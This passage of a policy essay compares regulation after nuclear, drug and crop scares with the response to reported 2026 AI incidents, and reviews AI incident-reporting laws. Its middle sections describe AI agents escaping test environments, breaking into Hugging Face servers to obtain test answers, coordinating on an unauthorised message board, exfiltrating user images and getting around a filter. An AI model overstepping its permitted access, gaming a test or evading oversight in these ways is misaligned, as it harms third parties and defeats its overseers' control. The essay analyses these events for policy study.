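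Makarin and colleagues leave out possible accidents at the missing reactors because they could not quantify them. A rough calculation suggests that this omission matters less than the others. If the 389 reactors had opened steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, so a reasonable guess is that the missing reactors would have had one. If it killed 4,000 people, as projections suggest Chernobyl will, and each lost 40 years, the loss would be 160,000 years of life. Even if the pollution estimate were a hundred times too high, the actual loss from pollution would still be about twenty times the loss from the accident.

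Accidents do harm beyond the deaths they cause. The emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl cost an estimated $68 billion and needed more than 500,000 workers.

### The cost of closing Germany's reactors

Germany provides better evidence because it closed existing reactors, so nobody has to guess how many would have been built. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures after Fukushima cost €3–8 billion a year. Most of this is the value of lives shortened by air pollution.

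Researchers used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to predict what each plant would have generated with and without Germany's nuclear closures. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. German coal plants did not generate much more in 2017 than in 2010, but the country was adding wind and solar power quickly and could have burned less coal if the reactors had kept running. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, the effects lasted through 2019, even after allowing for the growth of renewables.

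The size of the cost is uncertain. In a 2020 version of the paper, Jarvis and colleagues put it at about $12 billion a year, well above the range they later published. But *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate preprint, also found that the closures caused emissions that Germany could have avoided.

Closing reactors reduces the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. If a major accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, the ten reactors that closed by 2017 would need a combined accident risk of 1–2.7% a year to justify closing them at a cost of €3–8 billion a year. At the world's historical accident rate, the combined risk for ten reactors is about 0.15% a year.

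Japan's nuclear shutdown did harm in a different way. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather.

### Old reactors and missing designs

When a country stops building reactors, it tends to keep the old ones running. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older, relative to reactors in other countries. They then used a database of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014 to estimate how risk varies with a reactor's age and generation. The predicted risk rose with age at an increasing rate, and at any given age it was higher for earlier generations of reactor. By this measure, the risk in democracies rose, relative to other countries, by about a quarter of the overall average risk.

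These predictions are based on reactors' age and generation, though, and American experience doesn't fit them well. Benson found no sign that reactors that opened later were safer, and the number of reports from each reactor fell sharply as it aged. Better training and maintenance may have outweighed some harm from ageing. All the American reactors in Benson's data belonged to older generations, so the data don't cover the newest designs.

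Makarin and colleagues cite engineering estimates of 3 to 60 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years for the newest designs, compared with 1,000 for older reactors. Such estimates deserve some scepticism, because the figure for older reactors equals one accident every 100,000 reactor-years, and the actual rate has been about fifteen times higher. But the new designs could be safer than older ones even if they miss their targets, and many of them cool the core without pumps or operators.

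*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) compares American reactors and nuclear patents with a weighted mix of similar cases that the Three Mile Island accident did not affect. It estimates that without the accident, the country would have 200 more reactors, each reactor would be about three times as powerful, and 2.3 million fewer people would have died early from air pollution between 1979 and 2020.

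The estimate is hard to believe. If coal plants had caused 13,200 deaths in each of those years, as they did in 2010, the total would be about 550,000. Coal was dirtier in earlier decades, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The estimate also treats a slump in orders as a result of the accident, although the slump began five years earlier. Strict rules very likely delayed better reactors, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

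### Slower approval of medicines

Economists have argued for fifty years over whether the 1962 drug law, passed after thalidomide, did more harm than good. Sam Peltzman began the dispute in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the fall to the law.

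Peltzman then looked for a benefit. If the law had kept useless drugs off the market, doctors should have been less likely to stop prescribing new drugs after trying them. He found little change, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

One objection to Peltzman's estimate is that drug research was becoming harder everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that American regulation had a substantial effect, but a much smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Britain had also begun reviewing new drugs in 1963, so the comparison may understate regulation's effect.

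Peltzman's measure of benefits is weaker. It relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work, which is difficult when many patients recover anyway. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved for safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

Later evidence suggests that much of the harm came from slow reviews rather than from the standard of proof. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approvals became faster, though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs that had been approved.

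### What Europe lost and avoided by restricting modified crops

Nobody has shown that Europeans are healthier for having avoided genetically modified food, so any benefit of the restrictions probably lies in farming and the environment, where they also do harm. *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates that if European farmers grew five modified crops as widely as American farmers do, greenhouse-gas emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5% of the EU's emissions from farming. At €80 a tonne, that reduction would be worth about €2.6 billion a year, a little less than the low estimate for Germany's reactor closures.

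The saving depends on higher European yields leading farmers elsewhere to clear less land. This is plausible but hard to check, and yields might rise less in Europe, where farming is already intensive. Two of the three researchers worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours such technologies.

Europe did avoid one real problem, the heavier weedkiller use associated with weedkiller-tolerant soybeans. Perry, Ciliberto and colleagues (2016) studied thousands of American farmers between 1998 and 2011. Those who grew these soybeans used 28% more weedkiller than those who didn't, and the gap widened over time as weeds became resistant. However, farmers who grew insect-resistant maize used about 11% less insecticide than those who didn't.

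The two kinds of crop therefore had opposite effects on chemical use, and Europe's law restricted both because of how breeders had made them. A rule based on a crop's traits could have allowed the maize and limited the soybeans, but even the EU's 2026 rules for gene-edited plants are strict about both.

### Which rules did best

The best results came from rules that kept a technology in use and let inspectors act against its worst operators. The 1852 steamboat act and the reforms after Three Mile Island both did this. Because steamboats and reactors stayed in use, neither pushed people towards a more dangerous substitute.

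Inspection works best when small failures are common enough to learn from. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a study of how the nuclear industry responds to accidents, notes that minor events received much less attention than the three famous accidents but sometimes taught operators a lot. Inspection is less useful against a danger that gives no warning. Thalidomide's harm appeared only months after women took it, and by then it was irreversible. Requiring approval before sale makes more sense for such a product, provided the regulator has enough staff to decide quickly.

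Closing working reactors while coal plants were still running had the worst results. Bans can work well when the substitute is safer, as when unleaded petrol replaced leaded. A legislature considering a ban therefore needs to know what people will use instead, but few people ask about this in the months after an accident.

### Whether AI has a dirtier substitute

If a government restricts the most careful AI developers, their customers may turn to less careful ones, to companies abroad, or to open models, which anyone can download and run. Any of these could be more dangerous than the restricted systems, as coal was more dangerous than the nuclear power it replaced. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

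The comparison with AI has limits because coal could completely replace a nuclear reactor, while a substitute AI system may be less capable. For dangers that grow with capability, such as help with designing weapons, a weaker system could be safer even if its developer is careless. Some customers would also go back to having people do the work. And a rule that covers every developer selling in a large market leaves customers fewer exempt developers to switch to than a rule that covers only one country's firms.

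Substitution is probably a bigger problem for everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, where a mediocre model with poor safeguards can do a lot of harm. Regulators could check this by tracking which systems people switch to after a restriction, much as Jarvis and colleagues tracked which power plants replaced the closed reactors' output.

If every new AI model needs a long review, companies will keep older models in service, as with ageing reactors, even when a new version fixes their flaws. Newer models aren't always safer, so this would sometimes be an advantage. But a law could at least let developers fix a known flaw without waiting for approval of a whole new model.

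## AI's public incidents of 2026 and the political response

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If AI has had a focusing event, this incident is the obvious candidate. Ten weeks later President Trump signed a safety accord with six AI companies. But the accord is voluntary, the government had begun tightening its AI policy before the disclosure, and polls show no sign that the incident changed what Americans think of AI.

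### The break-in and later disclosures

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) had got into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its test, and it said so publicly the next day. No injuries were reported, and the agents obtained only a limited amount of private data.

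OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.

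Much of this effort was pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and that many kept going because they wrongly believed the test would check how they had found it. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how extensive that behaviour was.

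Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) collects press reports of them. In August a Meta model got into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments. In September OpenAI disclosed dozens more cases in which its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Its agents had also breached an Australian government website and sent a United Nations data service more than 16,000 requests, getting around a filter meant to block them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google made this public only when a newspaper asked.

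OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for two weeks in late July, and stopped again on 26 September after another agent escaped. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unwanted behaviour, though some came from exercises in which staff tried to provoke it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe.

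### Whether it was a focusing event

The Hugging Face incident meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and most people learned of OpenAI's part in it on the same day. But it did little harm, and its direct victim was a technology company that few voters had heard of. It also produced no images like those of oiled birds after the Exxon Valdez spill.

Such incidents no longer look rare. METR had documented dozens of them across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could weaken the public's reaction, since the twentieth escape is less newsworthy than the first. Or the incidents could have a cumulative effect, as Europe's regulatory failures did in Vogel's account, which a search for one decisive AI incident would miss.

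### Warning shot or good publicity?

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported reactions two days after the disclosure. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said the incident should be a "wake-up call" and expected more cyberattacks by AI systems acting alone if development continued on its current course. Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called it a "warning shot". He wanted developers to stop making models smarter, which would probably take an international agreement. He was unsure that this incident would persuade governments but thought the next one might.

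John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was less alarmed. People have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and the skills that help a model attack a system also help it defend one. Thickstun also pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to go public. In Thickstun's view, the company has always told stories about how dangerous its models are, and investors hear them as stories about how powerful the models are.

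There is some evidence that OpenAI used the incident to promote itself. Its first announcement invited security teams to apply for access to its models, and its August report adopted the phrase "warning shot". But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident quiet. The outside investigators also found a larger attack than people had assumed, and posting users' images online seems unlikely to impress investors. A company can also profit from a true story, so OpenAI's motives are weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

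The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, and that the real lesson is not that AI went rogue. The incident may be an example of this problem. Under an executive order Trump signed in June, the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. But the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A stricter version of the same rule would not have covered it, but a rule about how companies run their internal tests would have.

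Bengio and Klonick could both be right, because a serious incident can still lead to a law that addresses a different problem, as happened after thalidomide.

### What the government had done before July

The administration had spent much of 2025 trying to remove rules on AI. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, still lists the repeal of President Biden's AI policies among the administration's achievements.

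The change of direction came in spring 2026, as models became better at hacking. In April Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed the order on vetting new models. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models that month, which effectively took them off the market, and then helped the company make them more secure.

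This sequence fits the view that incidents speed up changes already under way. Regulation had also been tightening before Three Mile Island, though for most of a decade, compared with a few months here.

### Proposals, promises and laws

The table separates what people proposed from what they promised or put into effect.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on vetting new models | 2 June, before the disclosure | In effect, but voluntary for companies |
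| FRONTIER Act | By early August | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposed |
| US–China dialogue and channel for AI incidents | September | Announced |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Signed, but voluntary |
| Ten-person AI safety board | 29 September | Trump said he was considering it |

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, officials went through the vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A group of advocates made a similar complaint to Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies feared the government was quietly deciding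 who would get a head start. One critic called the framework a licensing regime.

The accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia, is the clearest American response to the summer's incidents. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", plainly a reference to the summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the companies committed to internal controls and board oversight.

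The accord looks more like a set of promises the companies made about themselves than the constitution Trump compared it to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Even a friendlier account, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), claims only a moral obligation, though it says the accord leaves room for later legislation.

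Some members of Congress wanted much more. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The more modest FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework.

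Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such break-ins. Some states had reporting laws, and the EU opened an inquiry into OpenAI under an act it had passed before the incident.

Diplomacy moved about as fast as domestic policy. Soares had called for talks with China in July, and by September the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Hugging Face incident may have helped, though the subject was already on China's agenda: Xi had warned of the need to keep AI under human control the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

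### What the polls show

Before the incident, most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and about the same share thought so afterwards. The table uses Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), three YouGov polls (2026), and a September poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Only the last two polls came after the disclosure.

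| Dates in 2026 | Source | "Too quickly" or "too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% |

The best comparison is between YouGov's polls of early June and late July, which seem to use the same question. The share fell by two points. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. A change nearly as large as the 23-point fall in support for new nuclear plants around the time of Three Mile Island is therefore very unlikely.

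The share fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among independents. Results for groups this small vary a lot from poll to poll, so either change is weak evidence of a shift in opinion.

Support for regulation was also high before July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, found that 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 65% in the spring, but the change is not statistically significant. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by an advocacy group, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative in the poll.

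Opinion of AI had been worsening well before July. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Without comparable figures from before July, the September polls can't show whether the incident had any effect.

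Opinion on AI can shift quickly when the issue is local. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. This rise happened without an accident and was much larger than any change that followed the Hugging Face incident.

A focusing event is supposed to raise a problem's importance, but the polls asked only whether AI is moving too fast. Someone who already thought so can start to care much more about the issue without changing their answer. A better test would be a survey experiment in which researchers give a randomly chosen half of the respondents an account of the break-in, then ask everyone how much AI regulation matters to their vote.

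### Compared with Three Mile Island and BSE

Governments reacted more forcefully to the earlier scares. After Three Mile Island, the US paused reactor licensing, and President Carter set up a commission of inquiry that reported within seven months. The EU banned exports of British beef a week after the BSE announcement of March 1996.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided by itself to stop training, how long to stop, and which outside investigators to use. The American government had shown in June that it could keep a model off the market, but there is no public sign that it used this power against OpenAI in July.

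The earlier scares were also much worse. The break-in injured nobody, which may be why the response was small, and a more serious incident could still act as a focusing event for AI.

A quick response is also a poor guide to the lasting one. In August 1996, five months after the BSE announcement, the beef ban was in place, but the moratorium on genetically modified crops was almost three years away. An observer could hardly have guessed that a scare about beef would matter so much for soybeans. By contrast, Sweden responded quickly to Three Mile Island by deciding to end nuclear power, but it closed no reactor for almost twenty years.

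The AI incidents could likewise have their main effect somewhere unexpected, such as on data centres, which people already oppose and local governments can block. This is a guess, but voters worried about rogue AI have little influence over OpenAI's tests and could vote against a local data centre instead.

### Too early for the three tests

The first test of lock-in is whether the law would have been different without the incident. Since Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response, the test can apply only to weaker measures. The June order came too early for the incident to have caused it. The summer's break-ins probably contributed to the accord, but Trump had other reasons to sign it five weeks before the midterm elections. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's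 handling of AI, and that company leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The White House has kept the June framework secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the accord added.

The second test, whether a rule outlasts the fear behind it, can't be applied until the fear fades. The polls suggest that this fear predates July and persists. If Congress passed a strict law next year and most voters still supported it in 2040, that would be ordinary democratic politics, not lock-in.

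So far, there is very little to hold a rule in place. A later president can withdraw an executive order, and a voluntary accord lasts only as long as the companies find it useful. Neither party has much of a stake in the issue either. In the September poll, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. After Chernobyl, by contrast, one of Germany's large parties committed to phasing out nuclear power.

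A new agency would be the clearest sign that the incidents had a lasting effect on regulation, because its staff would have a reason to defend its powers long after people had forgotten the Hugging Face incident. Trump's ten-person board would be a weak version of such an agency unless Congress gave it money and legal authority. The FRONTIER Act would come closer if it created a permanent office.

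A *licensing duty* would matter even more. The government can already review new models before release, so Congress could create one by making that review compulsory. Large companies might not object, since they have the staff to deal with regulators and some of their smaller rivals don't. If OpenAI or Google began to lobby for compulsory review, it would be a strong sign that the rule would last.

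*Spending on compliance* is harder to observe but may come first. The six signatories have promised audits and internal controls. If they hire thousands of people and rebuild their systems to keep those promises, they will have a reason to want competitors to bear the same burden, much like the producers in Swinnen and Vandemoortele's model. If the promises amount to a few reports a year, the companies can drop them at almost no cost.

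An established industry may have protected America's permissive rules on modified crops after StarLink, and the same forces could keep AI law permissive. AI was already well established when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in came rather late for an early incident. In the Annenberg survey that ended just before the disclosure, 79% of American adults said they had used AI in the past month. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion as they deployed the technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

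## Whether disclosing incidents brings better rules or a backlash

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from the companies that caused them, and each company had to decide how much to say. Announcing an incident invites investigations, bad press and perhaps a harsh law, all of which a company may avoid by keeping quiet. But silence leaves other firms exposed to the same fault, and people usually react worse to an incident that someone tried to hide.

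Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company D, exposure of a hidden incident would cost it C, and the chance of exposure is q. If the company cares only about its own losses, it will conceal the incident whenever q × C is less than D. With D at $10 million and C at $50 million, it will conceal the incident if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A government can lower D by going easy on companies that come forward, raise C by punishing concealment, or raise q by protecting whistleblowers. The calculation leaves out the harm the same fault might do to other people, which is the main reason for a government to want reports.

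### Four records of disclosure

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the public heard contradictory statements mostly because officials were confused. On the first morning, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, relying on the utility, told reporters that everything was under control. By late afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. Two days later, officials at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, misunderstood a radiation reading from directly above the plant and recommended an evacuation. NRC experts then disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, though in fact it could not. About 144,000 people left the area. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that neither the utility nor the NRC had planned how to inform the public.

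A more important failure, unrelated to the press, had come earlier. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned that the same mistake could cause a serious accident in other circumstances. He asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The NRC also knew about the event in Ohio, so a duty to report it would have changed little. The missing step was getting the warning to people who ran similar reactors.

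Soviet officials knew about a flaw in the Chernobyl reactor more than two years before it exploded. Its control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting the rods could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core instead of lowering it. Physicists measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants and promised changes, but had not made them by 26 April 1986, when the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button with nearly all the rods withdrawn.

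After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That August, its delegation told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the operators were mainly to blame. The agency's advisers accepted this account and corrected it only in 1992. The secrecy did lead governments to adopt one sensible rule by the end of September 1986, a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across a border.

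Federal guidelines told gene therapy researchers to report serious injuries in trials to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) immediately, but researchers mostly ignored this. After Jesse Gelsinger's death in September 1999, the NIH asked for a full account of trials that used the same kind of virus as his. Researchers disclosed 691 serious events, and they had reported only 39 of them (about 6%) on time. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the therapy probably caused only a small share of these events. Researchers had also told the FDA about many of them, but the FDA kept such reports confidential, while the NIH discussed them in public. When the total came out, it looked like a cover-up, and outsiders had no easy way to tell which events mattered.

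The driverless-car company Cruise is the clearest example of the harm an incomplete account of an incident can do. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, its staff meant to show a video rather than describe what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator.

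California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. These sums were trivial for its owner, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also had doubts about the cost and the competition.

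An honest account of the incident might have done Cruise very little harm, since a human driver had caused the first collision. California punished Cruise but not the rest of the driverless car industry. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and won approval to expand in March 2024. This is decent evidence that regulators can separate a dishonest company from its technology when a more trusted competitor is operating on the same streets. In 1979, the public saw American nuclear power as a single industry, so there was no such competitor.

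These cases make concealment look riskier than it is, because they can't include incidents that stayed hidden. They also don't show how the public would have reacted to prompt and complete disclosure, since Chernobyl, for example, would have been a catastrophe whatever the Soviet government had said about it.

### How aviation and nuclear power made reporting safer

American aviation's confidential reporting system came out of a near miss that one airline didn't share with others. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

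The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file them. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report for details. They then return the part of the form with the person's name as proof of filing, and remove identifying details before the report enters a public database. They alert the FAA when a report describes an urgent hazard. The system has received more than two million reports.

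A report protects the person who files it from a fine or a suspended licence only if they file within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. Even when a report protects the filer from a penalty, the FAA can record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

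Companies have a separate arrangement with the FAA. An airline that reports its own violation before the agency finds out can avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. Southwest Airlines abused this arrangement in 2007. It disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for more than a week with a friendly FAA inspector's approval. Six had cracks. The airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

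Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. The records showed that an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times near Washington's Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most of the event reports that nuclear plant operators must send it. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators share the lessons of their failures, keeps its reports and plant ratings confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold institute reports from a campaign group because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. The industry's insurer uses the ratings in setting premiums, so a poor rating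 can cost an operator money. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

This system failed at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the stuck valve. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The owner later admitted that its staff had misled the NRC about inspections of the lid, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Confidential sharing can spread lessons among operators who want to learn, but a regulator still needs its own inspectors to check the rest.

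### What the AI laws require

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own laws, the last of them two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, so none of these laws was a response to that disclosure.

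| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A state office | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
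| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of yearly sales | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

The version of New York's law that the governor first signed had fines ten times larger, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to wait for an internal investigation to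 finish. Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The definition of a reportable incident matters much more than the deadline. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

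1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.
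3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to bring out does not count.

Only the fourth category can cover a near miss. If a model escaped and copied itself to servers around the world, its developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt, unless the model had also practised the kind of deception that category covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". However, the act's preamble says that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and near misses are the best evidence of those risks.

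Fischer and Presta point out that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The EU's is somewhat wider. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

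### Applying the definitions to 2026

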